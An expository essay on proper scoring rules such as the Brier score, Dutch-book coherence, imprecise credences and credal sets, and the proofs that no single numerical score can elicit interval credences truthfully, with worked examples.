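# Eliciting imprecise or incoherent credences and the limits of proper scoring

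## Scoring rules, degrees of belief and the assumptions behind truthful reporting

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. Weather services use scoring rules to compare forecasters, and forecasting tournaments use them to pick winners. Economists, statisticians and philosophers also use them to elicit beliefs, by making it in a person's interest to report how likely she really thinks an event is. Certain scoring rules provably do this if she has one exact probability for each event and her probabilities fit together. Many forecasters don't meet these conditions. A person may feel only that a chance lies somewhere between 60% and 80%, or her probabilities for rain and for no rain may add up to more than 100%. When a language model prints "70%", it is unclear whether the model has any opinion that the number could match.

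A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) sets out the standard view before turning to its rivals. On this view, a rational person's credences obey the axioms of probability. No credence is below 0, a proposition that must be true gets 1, and when two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of their credences. Credences that obey the axioms are coherent. Someone with credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.5 that it won't has incoherent credences, since the two should add up to 1.

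Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used bets to explain what makes a person's credence in rain 0.6 rather than 0.7. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if it rains and nothing otherwise. A credence of 0.6 means that the person is indifferent between buying and selling the ticket at a price of 0.60. This suggests eliciting credences by asking people for their prices. De Finetti came to distrust this method, for reasons that are easier to see by comparison with a scoring rule.

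### The Brier score and strict propriety

The best-known scoring rule is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who reports a 0.6 probability of rain scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if it rains and 0.6² = 0.36 if it doesn't.

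Suppose she believes that rain is 60% likely and wants to keep her expected loss as low as she can. If she reports 0.6, she expects to lose 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. A report of 0.5 costs 0.25 whatever the weather. A report of 0.7 also comes to 0.25 in expectation, and a confident 1 comes to 0.40. The honest report does best, and this holds for every credence. Write p for her credence and x for her report:

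Expected loss = p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x²

= (x − p)² + p(1 − p).

Her report does not affect the term p(1 − p), which is the loss she has to expect because the weather is uncertain. The term (x − p)² is zero when x equals p and positive otherwise, so her only best report is p. Misreporting adds the square of the difference between x and p to her expected loss, so small misreports add little. For example, reporting 0.65 when p is 0.6 adds only 0.0025.

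In *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane define a scoring rule for an event as a pair of functions, where g₁ gives the loss if the event happens and g₀ gives the loss if it doesn't. The rule is proper if, for every degree of belief p between 0 and 1, reporting x = p minimises the expected loss p·g₁(x) + (1 − p)·g₀(x). It is strictly proper if no other report does so. Strictness matters for elicitation because a rule that assigned the same loss to every report would be proper, but nobody would learn anything from the reports.

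Some scoring rules that look sensible don't encourage truthful reports. Suppose the loss is the distance between report and outcome, without the square. If the forecaster with credence 0.6 in rain reports x, she expects to lose 0.6(1 − x) + 0.4x, which simplifies to 0.6 − 0.2x. This falls all the way up to x = 1, so she minimises her expected loss by claiming to be certain of rain. Her expected loss is then 0.40, compared with 0.48 if she reports her actual credence.

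### De Finetti's two tests of coherence

The Italian probabilist de Finetti proposed two tests of whether someone's probabilities are coherent. In one, a bookie sets a price for a ticket on each event, which pays 1 if the event happens. A gambler then decides how many of each ticket to buy from him or sell to him at those prices. The bookie's prices are incoherent if some finite set of trades would make him lose at least some fixed positive amount in every possible state of the world. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. For example, if the bookie prices rain at 0.60 and no rain at 0.50, the gambler can sell him both tickets for 1.10. Exactly one ticket pays 1, so the bookie loses 0.10 whether or not it rains.

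The other test uses a scoring rule instead of a gambler. A forecaster announces a probability for each event, and her score is the sum of the Brier losses. Her forecasts are incoherent if they are dominated, meaning that some rival set of forecasts would have a smaller total loss in every possible state. Take 0.6 for rain and 0.5 for no rain again. The total loss is 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41 if it rains and 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61 if it stays dry. The rival pair 0.55 and 0.45 loses 0.405 if it rains and 0.605 if it stays dry, so it dominates the original pair.

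De Finetti proved that the two tests reject exactly the same sets of probabilities, using a geometric argument that moves an incoherent forecast to the nearest coherent one. Schervish and colleagues extended the equivalence to other strictly proper rules under mild conditions. Either test can therefore serve as the definition of coherence.

Betting differs from scoring as a way of finding out what somebody thinks, because a bookie has an opponent and can profit by guessing what the opponent believes. Say the bookie's credence in rain is 0.6, and he suspects that the gambler would pay up to 0.80 for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. If the bookie names his honest price of 0.60, the gambler buys and the bookie expects to break even. If he names 0.75, the gambler still buys and the bookie expects to make 0.15 on each ticket. The price he announces then depends more on his guess about the gambler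 than on his own credence in rain.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, consider the extreme case in which the gambler already knows whether the event will happen and so always takes the winning side. At a price of q the bookie loses 1 − q per ticket if it rains and q if it doesn't, so a bookie with credence 0.6 expects to lose 0.6(1 − q) + 0.4q. This is the same formula as for the unsquared distance above, so he should again name a price of 1. His price therefore shows only whether his credence is above or below one half.

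The Brier score involves no opponent, and a strictly proper score gives the forecaster no reason to guess at anyone else's opinion. But it ensures truthful reporting only if she cares about nothing except her expected score and the currency she is paid in is worth the same to her in all outcomes. Schervish and colleagues mention an agent who prefers different forecasts depending on which of two currencies pays the Brier score, because the exchange rate between them varies with the state of the world. If a forecaster with credence 0.6 in rain owes her loss in a currency worth twice as much on wet days, her expected loss from reporting x is 1.2(1 − x)² + 0.4x², and her best report is 0.75. A forecaster may also have reason to misreport if she owns an umbrella shop or wants to look decisive in front of a client.

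### Credences that cover a range

An urn holds ten balls. Three are known to be red, and the colours of the other seven are unknown. How likely is a ball drawn at random to be red?

Splitting the difference on the seven unknown balls gives a credence of 0.65, which is also the right credence for an urn known to hold 65 red balls out of 100. There is almost no evidence for that number in the first case, but a lot in the second. The philosopher James Joyce has argued that a model of belief should represent this difference, and that a single probability doesn't.

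The alternative is to let a set of probabilities represent the opinion. For the urn, the set would contain every probability of red from 0.3, if none of the other seven is red, to 1, if all of them are. Such a credence is imprecise, and the set of probability distributions that represents it is a credal set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this set to a committee whose members each have exact probabilities but disagree. The lower probability of an event is the smallest that any member gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. Red has a lower probability of 0.3 and an upper probability of 1. The bounds for not-red, 0 and 0.7, follow from these, because the upper probability of an event is always 1 minus the lower probability of its negation.

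In betting terms, the believer will buy a ticket on red for up to 0.30, won't sell one for less than 1, and won't trade at prices in between. Asking for both her buying and selling prices won't reliably elicit an imprecise credence, again because of the expert gambler. As Schervish and colleagues point out, a bookie who is allowed two prices and fears an expert can make himself perfectly safe by offering to buy at 0 and sell at 1. Nobody then trades with him, and nobody learns anything about what he thinks.

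There is some evidence that people treat unknown chances differently from known ones. Daniel Ellsberg described an urn of ninety marbles, with thirty red and the rest blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and many of them would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability function fits both choices, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the reverse. A credal set makes the pattern at least intelligible, since the probability of red is exactly one third while that of blue could be anything from 0 to two thirds. The psychology is disputed. Some experiments find the pattern less common than its fame suggests, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein interpret it as ordinary suspicion that whoever offers the bet may have rigged the urn.

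The source of the imprecision also matters. A person might have an exact credence but be bad at introspection, so that she can only say "somewhere around 60 to 80 per cent". Or she might have no exact credence. Katie Steele has noted that only the second possibility explains Ellsberg's choices. A rational chooser who had an exact probability but couldn't see it clearly would still act on a single probability, and no single probability fits those choices.

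### Choosing with a credal set

A forecaster with an imprecise credence cannot simply minimise her expected loss, because each report gives her a range of expected losses. Reporting 0.65 for a red ball has an expected Brier loss of about 0.33 if the chance of red is 0.3, and of about 0.12 if the chance is 1. Reporting 0.5 has a loss of 0.25 either way. Neither report is better in both cases, so she needs a decision rule to choose between them.

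There are several decision rules for imprecise probabilities, and they disagree. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares them on a coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70. The chooser picks one of six options. The numbers are gains, so higher is better, and the last two columns give the lowest and highest expected gain over that range of probabilities.

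| Option | Gain if heads | Gain if tails | Lowest expected gain | Highest expected gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 |

- Gamma-maximin picks the option whose worst expected result over the credal set is best, which here is option 5, with 2.35 against 2.28 for option 3.
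- The Hurwicz criterion ranks options by a weighted average of their worst and best expected results, and with equal weights it picks option 3, at 2.49.
- E-admissibility keeps every option that is best in expectation for at least one probability in the set, which leaves option 2 (if heads has a probability of 0.4 or less), option 3 (from 0.4 to two thirds) and option 1 (from two thirds up).
- Maximality throws out an option only if some single rival has a higher expected gain at every probability in the set, so option 4 goes (option 5 always beats it), option 6 goes (option 1 always beats it), and options 1, 2, 3 and 5 stay.

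Option 5 is not the best choice at any probability, but no single alternative is better at every probability. Troffaes gives a reason to drop it. Choosing option 2 with probability one fifth and option 3 with probability four fifths gives an expected gain of 2.40 whether the coin lands heads or tails, which is better than the sure 2.35 from option 5. He finds it hard to say which rule is right in general and thinks the choice depends on what the decision maker wants. Gamma-maximin suits someone who cares about the worst-case expected gain, but it usually selects a single option even when the chooser knows nothing. Under E-admissibility and maximality, the set of acceptable options shrinks as the credal set does.

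A forecaster's report depends heavily on her decision rule. For the urn under the Brier score, a forecaster who follows gamma-maximin reports 0.5, because that report guarantees an expected loss of 0.25 and every other report has a higher worst-case expected loss. She would also report 0.5 if her credence were the interval from 0.4 to 0.6, or from 0 to 1, so her report doesn't reveal her credence. Her report also depends on the scoring rule. Schervish and colleagues construct another strictly proper rule, with loss 1 − 3x² + 2x³ if the event happens and 2x³ if it doesn't, and under that rule the gamma-maximin report for the same urn is about 0.577. If she follows E-admissibility or maximality instead, every report from 0.3 to 1 is acceptable to her, and the score gives her no basis for choosing among them.

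The proofs that no single numerical score can elicit imprecise credences build on this problem. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) concludes from the same problem that a forecaster cannot resolve her indecision on her own without removing the uncertainty that caused it, so whoever is going to use the forecast has to tell her which subjective preferences to resolve it by.

### What the guarantee assumes

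The two-line derivation for the Brier score works only if the symbol p stands for something, which requires three assumptions about the forecaster.

The argument that proper scoring rules encourage truthful reporting assumes that the forecaster has a degree of belief before anyone asks for it. But a score can be computed for any number, including one made up on the spot. The philosopher Adam Elga imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then another tube of toothpaste. If pressed, most people could give a probability that the next item will be toothpaste, but the Brier score of their answer wouldn't show whether they already held that opinion or had just invented it. This problem is worse for language models, which will put a percentage on almost any statement.

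The theorem also assumes that the forecaster has a single credence for each event. In the urn example, p can be anything from 0.3 to 1, so the expected loss (x − p)² + p(1 − p) gives a family of curves, each with its minimum at a different report x. No single report minimises expected loss for every p, so the forecaster needs a further decision rule to choose one, and the theorem doesn't supply it.

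Finally, the credences have to obey the probability axioms, an assumption the derivation uses implicitly when it gives the dry day a weight of 1 − p. If the forecaster with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain weights each possible loss by her own credence in it, her weighted loss from reporting x for rain is 0.6(1 − x)² + 0.5x². This is lowest at x = 0.6/1.1, or about 0.545. Likewise, her best report for no rain is about 0.455. A strictly proper score therefore gives her a reason to misreport both credences, and because the two reports add up to 1, she will look coherent to anyone who reads them.

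## Proofs that no single numerical score elicits imprecise credences

A forecaster whose credence can't be expressed as a single number can report an interval instead, such as 0.6 to 0.8 for rain. But if the interval is scored with a single number that changes continuously with it, some forecasters will do at least as well by reporting an interval that doesn't match their credence.

Most of the argument needs only one event. A report [p, q] has lower end p and upper end q, and a point forecast is the case p = q. A scoring rule assigns each report a loss of g₁(p, q) if the event happens and g₀(p, q) if it doesn't. A strictly proper rule for intervals would make [p, q] the only best report for a forecaster whose lower and upper probabilities are p and q. Which report is best depends on how she chooses with a credal set. The proofs make different assumptions about this, which affects how much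 they rule out.

### Two scores that reward false precision

In *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (2011), Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane generalised the Brier score from single numbers to pairs of lower and upper forecasts. Proposition 5 in the 2012 version of the paper states that no continuous real-valued scoring rule is strictly proper for interval forecasts.

One candidate rule scores an interval [p, q] by its more favourable end, so the loss is (1 − q)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. With this loss alone, the report [0, 1] would lose nothing in either case, so the rule adds a penalty equal to the interval's width, q − p. Whether or not the event happens, the report [0.25, 0.75] then loses 1/16 + 1/2 = 9/16, while the point forecast 0.5 loses 1/4. A forecaster whose credence really is [0.25, 0.75] should therefore report a precise 0.5.

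The same is true of every interval. Switching from an interval [p, q] of width w to its midpoint lowers the loss by w(q − w/4) if the event happens and by w(1 − p − w/4) if it doesn't. Both reductions are positive because q and 1 − p are each at least w.

Changing the size of the penalty doesn't help. Suppose it is c times the width. Then [0, 1] loses c whether or not the event happens, while 0.5 still loses 1/4. If c is above 1/4, a forecaster who knows nothing should report 0.5. If c is below 1/4, a forecaster with a credence of exactly 0.5 should report [0, 1]. If c is exactly 1/4, the two reports always lose the same amount, so the rule gives no reason to choose one over the other.

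The other candidate scores the two ends separately and adds the results. The loss for the lower end, p, is (1 − p)² if the event happens and 1 + p² if it doesn't. The loss for the upper end, q, is 1 + (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. Each is a Brier score with 1 added in one of the two cases.

The charges make each score, used alone, elicit one end of the interval truthfully from a forecaster who follows gamma-maximin, meaning that she minimizes her worst expected loss. If the event has probability r and she reports p as the lower end, her expected loss on that end is r(1 − p)² + (1 − r)(1 + p²), which never rises as r rises. Her worst case is therefore the smallest probability in her credal set, and reporting that probability minimizes her loss in that case. The upper end works the same way, with the largest probability as the worst case.

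The two losses do not elicit the interval when they are added together. Whatever happens, the report [0, 1] loses 2 and the point forecast 0.5 loses 1.5. The two penalties sum to 1 in both cases, so they no longer affect the choice between reports. The rest of the loss is (1 − p)² + (1 − q)² if the event happens and p² + q² if it doesn't. Either way, the midpoint loses less than the interval by half the square of the interval's width. A gamma-maximin forecaster who faces the sum considers the worst case of the total, rather than a separate worst case for each part.

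### The general proof

A cleverer formula might seem to be the answer. Proposition 5 shows that there isn't one, at least among continuous rules. It helps to draw the possible reports on a graph, with the lower end on the horizontal axis and the upper end on the vertical axis. The valid intervals fill a triangle with corners at [0, 0], [0, 1] and [1, 1], and the point forecasts lie along its sloping side. The proof supposes that some continuous rule is strictly proper and derives a contradiction:

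1. Take two different reports, b and c. Report c cannot be at least as good as b in both cases. If it were, a forecaster whose credence is b could switch to c at no risk, and b would not be her only best report.
2. It follows that two different reports can't have the same loss if the event happens. If they did, one of them would have a loss no larger than the other's if the event doesn't happen, and it would then be at least as good in both cases. So the value of g₁ alone must identify the report.
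3. Now pick two reports and draw two routes between them through the triangle, which meet only at their ends. The loss g₁ has different values at the two ends. It changes without jumps along each route, so on each route it must pass through the value halfway between them. This means that two different reports have the same g₁, which step 2 ruled out.

In mathematical terms, g₁ would have to be a continuous one-to-one map from a two-dimensional triangle to a line, and no such map exists.

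The rule that adds the lower and upper scores is an example. If the event happens, the point forecast 0.2 loses 2.28 and the point forecast 0.8 loses 1.08, so the halfway value is 1.68. One route from 0.2 to 0.8 passes through the point forecasts and reaches 1.68 at about 0.417. Another raises the upper end first and then the lower end, and reaches 1.68 at the interval [0.2, 0.8]. These two reports tie if the event happens, but if it doesn't, 0.417 loses about 1.35 and [0.2, 0.8] loses 1.68. A forecaster who believes [0.2, 0.8] therefore never loses more by reporting 0.417.

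Step 1 assumes that a forecaster who finds one report acceptable also finds acceptable any report that is at least as good in both cases. Gamma-maximin, the Hurwicz criterion, E-admissibility and maximality all meet this condition, so the proof applies under any of these rules.

The proof needs reports that vary in two dimensions. There is only one route from 0.2 to 0.8 through the point forecasts, which is why the Brier score can be strictly proper for them. The same would be true of a form that accepted only intervals of a fixed width, such as 0.1. But a form that lets the two ends vary independently, even by a tiny amount, allows two routes.

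### Six premises and the cost of dropping each

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, apply the same reasoning to belief. Their target is James Joyce, who combines his case for imprecise credences with the view that credences are rational or not in virtue of their accuracy, meaning their closeness to the truth. In this setting a measure of inaccuracy plays the part of the scoring rule, and a belief state plays the part of the report. Their Theorem 3.1 proves that six premises are jointly inconsistent:

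- Admissibility: if a person counts belief state c as rational, and d is at least as accurate as c whatever the truth is, she also counts d as rational.
- Imprecision: a belief state is a set of numbers between 0 and 1.
- Quantifiability: a non-negative real number measures how inaccurate a belief state is.
- Extensionality: inaccuracy depends only on the belief state and on whether the proposition is true.
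- Strict Immodesty: a rational person counts her own belief state, and no other, as rational.
- Continuity: similar intervals are similarly inaccurate.

Strict Immodesty corresponds to strict propriety, and Admissibility is the condition on decision rules that step 1 used. Continuity requires a notion of distance between intervals, and Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler assume only that this distance respects a minimal ordering. For example, if Carole's interval is [0.4, 0.9], then Alison's [0.1, 0.5] must be at least as far from it as Bill's [0.2, 0.6], because both of Alison's bounds are farther from Carole's than Bill's are.

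They regard Admissibility and Extensionality as the core of the accuracy-based approach, so they don't consider dropping either. Admissibility can look doubtful if rationality also depends on evidence, since Bill's beliefs might be exactly as accurate as Carole's while only Carole has good grounds for hers. They therefore use "rational" to mean rational on grounds of accuracy alone. In elicitation, dropping Admissibility would mean relying on forecasters to turn down reports that could never cost them anything. Dropping Extensionality would mean basing payments partly on something other than the report and the outcome, such as the forecaster's evidence, which the person running the scheme usually can't observe. Randomised scores relax Extensionality because the payment also depends on a lottery.

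Dropping Imprecision means going back to one number per proposition and losing the distinction between the urn with seven unknown balls and a fully known one. Switching to another model of uncertainty does not always avoid the theorem. It also covers Dempster–Shafer functions, which spread weight over sets of possibilities, and ranking functions, which grade how strongly a person disbelieves something.

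Allowing credal sets that aren't intervals doesn't avoid the theorem either. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler imagine finding a coin across the street from a factory that makes only two kinds of coin, one landing heads a quarter of the time and the other three quarters. The sensible credal set contains only 1/4 and 3/4. The theorem requires only that the possible belief states include all the closed intervals, so adding sets like this one doesn't remove the contradiction among the intervals.

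#### Jumps in the score

Continuity looks like the easiest premise to give up, since a measure of inaccuracy might reasonably jump in some places. An exact credence may reflect much stronger evidence than a narrow interval, so the measure might jump where the interval shrinks to a point. It might also jump where someone is certain of a falsehood.

Proposition 5 leaves this possibility open, because it shows only that a strictly proper rule must have a jump somewhere. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler prove that, if the other premises hold, there is no open set of interval reports on which the loss is continuous, whether the event happens or not. This is because the two routes in step 3 can lie inside any patch of the triangle, however small. A few jumps at the edges are therefore not enough. The rule would have to jump somewhere among the intervals whose ends lie within 0.001 of 0.6 and 0.8, and likewise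 around every other interval. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler describe such a rule as discontinuous almost everywhere, which is a little stronger than what they prove, since a function can jump somewhere in every patch and still be continuous at most individual points.

One rule with such jumps shuffles the decimal digits of p and q together into one number z, so that [0.25, 0.75] becomes 0.2755. The loss is 1 − z if the event happens and z if it doesn't. Different intervals have different values of z (if 1 is written as 0.999…), so no report is at least as good as another in both cases. The loss jumps because [0.6, 0.8] becomes 0.68 while [0.5999, 0.8] becomes about 0.589, so lowering one end by a ten-thousandth changes the loss by about 0.09. But the rule still doesn't elicit credences. Its loss is the unsquared distance between z and the outcome, so a forecaster with an exact credence of 0.6 again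 does best by claiming to be certain. Avoiding the contradiction in steps 1 and 2 is therefore necessary for strict propriety but not sufficient.

Jumps in the score do not help a rule that keeps the ordinary Brier score for point forecasts and never assigns a negative loss. Let x be any interval's loss if the event happens. If x is more than 1, the point forecast 0 is better if the event happens, when it loses 1, and at least as good if it doesn't, when it loses 0. If x is 1 or less, some point forecast also loses x if the event happens, so whichever of the two reports does better if the event doesn't happen is at least as good as the other in both cases. This argument uses a single interval and assumes nothing about how the rule scores neighbouring ones. Miriam Schoenfield uses a related argument to deny that accuracy gives anyone a reason to have imprecise credences.

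#### Infinite scores and scores that aren't numbers

Allowing infinite losses does not avoid the contradiction. An infinite loss might be appropriate for the interval [0, 1], which is completely uninformative, or for a credence of 0 in something true. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler's proof already allows for such losses. Different reports must still have different losses if the event happens, so at most one report can have an infinite loss in that case, and the contradiction arises among the others.

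Dropping Quantifiability therefore requires measuring inaccuracy with something quite unlike a number. According to Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, Joyce favours this for imprecise credences. For example, the inaccuracy of the interval credence from 1/3 to 2/3 could be the range of Brier losses for its points, from 1/9 to 4/9.

They object that the argument for this proves too much. Suppose Jim strongly believes that it often rains in Seattle and that Munich is in northern Germany. He is close to the truth about Seattle and far from it about Munich, and his overall accuracy depends on how much each question matters. If an imprecise credence has no single degree of inaccuracy, it is hard to see why Jim's exact credences should have one. But existing accuracy-based arguments for obeying the probability axioms rely on such a number, so giving it up would undermine them.

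This objection is weaker if the aim is only to elicit a report, since the person running the scheme doesn't need a theory of accuracy. For this purpose, Seidenfeld and colleagues themselves replace the single number with a lexicographic score, an ordered list of losses in which later entries matter only when earlier ones tie.

#### Weakening Strict Immodesty

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler conclude that Strict Immodesty should be replaced with Mild Immodesty, which says that a rational person must count her own belief state as rational but may count others as rational too. Many measures meet this weaker condition. One gives every belief state an inaccuracy of 7, whatever the truth is. A more sensible one scores each interval by its midpoint, so [0, 1] gets the same score as a precise 0.5. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler also prove that, given further plausible conditions, any such measure treats an interval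 as if it were a single point inside it.

A philosopher of belief may find this acceptable, but it defeats the purpose of elicitation, because a forecaster whose credence is [0, 1] then has no incentive to report that interval rather than 0.5.

#### More than one proposition

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler add that the theorem extends to any finite number of propositions, a point they credit to Catrin Campbell-Moore. The proof of this extension uses a harder theorem from topology, that no continuous one-to-one map takes a region of higher dimension into a space of lower dimension.

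The extension works if a belief state is a credal set over all the combinations of truth values, because describing such a set takes more numbers than there are combinations. It is less clear whether it works when someone reports separate intervals for three unrelated events. Such a report contains six numbers. The events have eight combinations of outcomes, so there are eight losses, and any seven of them must identify the report. Six is less than seven, so this count gives no contradiction. A rule that scores each event separately and adds the scores would still fail, because the proof for a single event applies to each part.

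### Starting from complete ignorance

The proofs so far let the forecaster use almost any decision rule but depend on continuity. Theorem 4.2 of *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* doesn't need continuity, because it requires more of a truthful report. There, a scoring rule is proper if the honest report has an expected loss no higher than that of any other report under every probability in the forecaster's credal set. It is strictly proper if the honest report also has a lower expected loss under at least one of those probabilities.

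Suppose a forecaster knows nothing about an event, so that her credence is [0, 1]. For her to report this honestly, [0, 1] must do at least as well as every other report at every probability from 0 to 1. At probability 1, only the loss if the event happens counts, and at probability 0, only the loss if it doesn't happen counts. Reporting [0, 1] must therefore be at least as good as any other report whether or not the event happens.

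Now take a forecaster with an exact credence of 0.6. By her own probability, honestly reporting 0.6 must have an expected loss no higher than reporting [0, 1]. But 0.6 loses at least as much as [0, 1] in each case, and she gives both cases some weight. So the two reports must have exactly the same loss in each case.

The same reasoning covers every other point forecast strictly between 0 and 1. It also covers every wider interval, because each contains some probability strictly between 0 and 1 at which the honest report has to match [0, 1]. All these reports must therefore have the same two losses, so the rule can't be strictly proper. A forecaster with credence 0.6, for example, does just as well by reporting [0, 1].

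According to the theorem, a proper rule must be constant across all forecasts, but the argument proves slightly less. The loss when the event happens can differ from the loss when it doesn't, so a rule that gives every forecaster a loss of 5 on wet days and 2 on dry days counts as proper. A rule may also give a larger loss to a forecast of exactly 1 if the event doesn't happen, because a forecaster who is certain of the event gives no weight to that possibility. Likewise, it may give a larger loss to a forecast of exactly 0 if the event does happen. These exceptions don't help elicit the credences of anyone who is even slightly uncertain.

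The argument doesn't use continuity or the shape of the space of reports, so it also applies to a form with a few boxes to tick, such as 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, plus a box for "no idea". The triangle proof doesn't apply to such a form, because there are no continuous paths between reports in a finite list.

The weak point is the definition of a proper score in Theorem 4.2, which requires the honest report to have the lowest expected loss under every probability in the credal set. A forecaster can have good reason to be honest even when this condition fails. For example, the earlier score for the lower end has losses (1 − p)² and 1 + p², and the chance of drawing a red ball from the urn is anything from 0.3 to 1. Reporting the true lower end, 0.3, has an expected loss of 0.91 if the chance is 0.3 and 0.49 if it is 1. Reporting 0.5 instead gives 0.95 and 0.25. A forecaster who follows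 gamma-maximin compares the worst-case losses, 0.91 and 0.95, and truthfully reports 0.3. Yet the score isn't proper by the theorem's definition, because the false report has the lower expected loss if the chance is 1.

### Which reports and rules each result covers

| Result | What the honest report must achieve | Rules it excludes | Reports it covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seidenfeld and colleagues, Proposition 5 | It is the only best report under a decision rule that minimises expected loss when the credence is exact | Continuous rules with finite losses | Intervals for one event |
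| Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, Theorem 3.1 | It is the only acceptable one under any choice of acceptable reports that respects Admissibility | Rules that are continuous on any open set of intervals, even with infinite losses | Any family of sets that includes all closed intervals, and some other models of belief |
| *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Theorem 4.2 | Its expected loss is no higher than any rival's at every probability in the credal set, and lower at one or more | All rules that fix the loss from the report and the outcome, continuous or not | Any list of reports that includes exact probabilities and complete ignorance |

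Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler point out that their theorem, unlike Proposition 5, doesn't assume that a person with an exact credence minimises expected loss. Rejecting expected loss as a guide to choice therefore doesn't avoid the contradiction.

Theorem 4.2 requires the most of a scoring rule. If a rule were strictly proper in its sense, no report could be at least as good as another in both cases, so the triangle proof already rules out continuous rules of this kind. Theorem 4.2 also rules out discontinuous rules and finite lists of reports, but only for a forecaster who won't settle on a report unless every probability in her credal set agrees. For someone who follows gamma-maximin or the Hurwicz criterion, the case against a single score depends on continuity. That case still seems strong, since anyone designing a real payment scheme would want to avoid jumps. Few people can tell whether their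 lower probability is 0.6 or 0.5999, and their payment shouldn't depend heavily on the difference.

All three results concern a forecaster who gives one report and receives one score. Schervish and colleagues describe a different procedure, which uses an ordinary strictly proper score for point forecasts and considers the whole set of point forecasts that a person finds acceptable under it. If she follows E-admissibility, this set is exactly her credal set, whichever strictly proper score they use. For the coin from the factory, it contains only 1/4 and 3/4. If she follows maximality, it also includes everything in between, so it shows the two ends but not the gap. It is difficult to get her to reveal the whole set, because the score applies to each forecast separately and doesn't penalise her for reporting 1/4 but omitting 3/4.

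## Arguments over what the impossibility proofs show about belief

An imprecise credence may be good to hold even if no payment would get anyone to report it. Philosophers have nevertheless used the impossibility proofs to argue about which credences are rational.

Joyce holds that every rule about what to believe must follow from the aim of accuracy, so, given the proofs, he seems to have to give up either imprecise credences or measuring accuracy with a single number.

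### Whether accuracy ever favours an imprecise credence

Suppose all you know about a coin is that its chance of landing heads lies between 0.05 and 0.95. Joyce thinks that a credence of exactly 0.5 is irrational here, because it treats the other possible chances as if you had some reason to rule them out. Your credal set should instead contain every value from 0.05 to 0.95. Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, argues that an interest in accuracy can't support this requirement. She uses four premises:

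- Permission: nobody has to hold a belief state if, on every acceptable measure, some alternative is at least as accurate whatever the truth is.
- Extension: a measure for imprecise credences must agree with some plausible measure for exact ones, which changes without jumps.
- Boundedness: inaccuracy runs from 0, for someone certain of the truth, to 1, for someone certain of a falsehood.
- Probabilistic Admissibility: if a belief state obeys the probability axioms, no rival is at least as accurate in every case and more accurate in some case.

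For the proof, let r be the inaccuracy of [0.05, 0.95] if the coin lands heads. As an exact credence in heads rises from 0 to 1, its inaccuracy on heads falls continuously from 1 to 0, so some exact credence also has inaccuracy r on heads. If the interval and this exact credence differed in inaccuracy on tails, one would be as accurate as the other on heads and more accurate on tails, which Admissibility rules out. So the two are equally accurate however the coin lands, and by Permission nobody has to hold the interval.

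This argument doesn't use Strict Immodesty, the demand that a rational person count only her own belief state as rational. Its weakest premise is probably Admissibility. Schoenfield defends it by arguing that if her opponents think every credal set is required by some body of evidence, they can hardly accept a measure on which some of those sets are sure to do worse than a rival.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler reach a similar result, their Theorem 4.1, from different premises. They assume less about rationality, only that a rational person counts her own belief state as rational and avoids any state that another beats whatever the truth is. They assume more about the measure:

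- If every number in one credal set is closer to the truth than every number in another, the first set is more accurate.
- Adding numbers that are farther from the truth than any already in the set can't make it more accurate. Someone with credence 0.99 in a truth gains nothing by widening it to [0.9, 0.99].
- Adding numbers that are closer to the truth can't make the set less accurate, so widening [0.9, 0.99] to [0.9, 1] does no harm.

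If the inaccuracy score is numerical and continuous, it follows that every imprecise credence is exactly as inaccurate as some exact credence within its range, whether the proposition is true or false. Schoenfield's premises imply that a matching exact credence exists, but not that it lies within the range.

The exact credence that is as inaccurate as an interval has to be the same whether the proposition is true or false. Suppose instead that [0.6, 0.8] were as inaccurate as 0.65 if the proposition is true and as inaccurate as 0.75 if it is false. An exact 0.7 would then be more accurate than the interval either way, so nobody could rationally hold the interval. If the two numbers were swapped, the interval would be more accurate than 0.7 either way, so nobody could rationally hold 0.7.

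Midpoint scoring is one such measure, and it gives [0, 1] the same score as 0.5. The theorem allows other matching points, such as one a quarter of the way up each interval, but then [0, 1] just ties with a different exact credence, in this case 0.25.

The tie removes one reason for having imprecise credences. It also prevents elicitation, regardless of Permission or any view about what makes beliefs rational.

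### Inaccuracy that isn't a single number

Joyce responds by measuring the inaccuracy of an imprecise credence as a range. For the mystery coin, the Brier losses of the credences in the interval run from 0.0025 to 0.9025, whichever way the coin lands.

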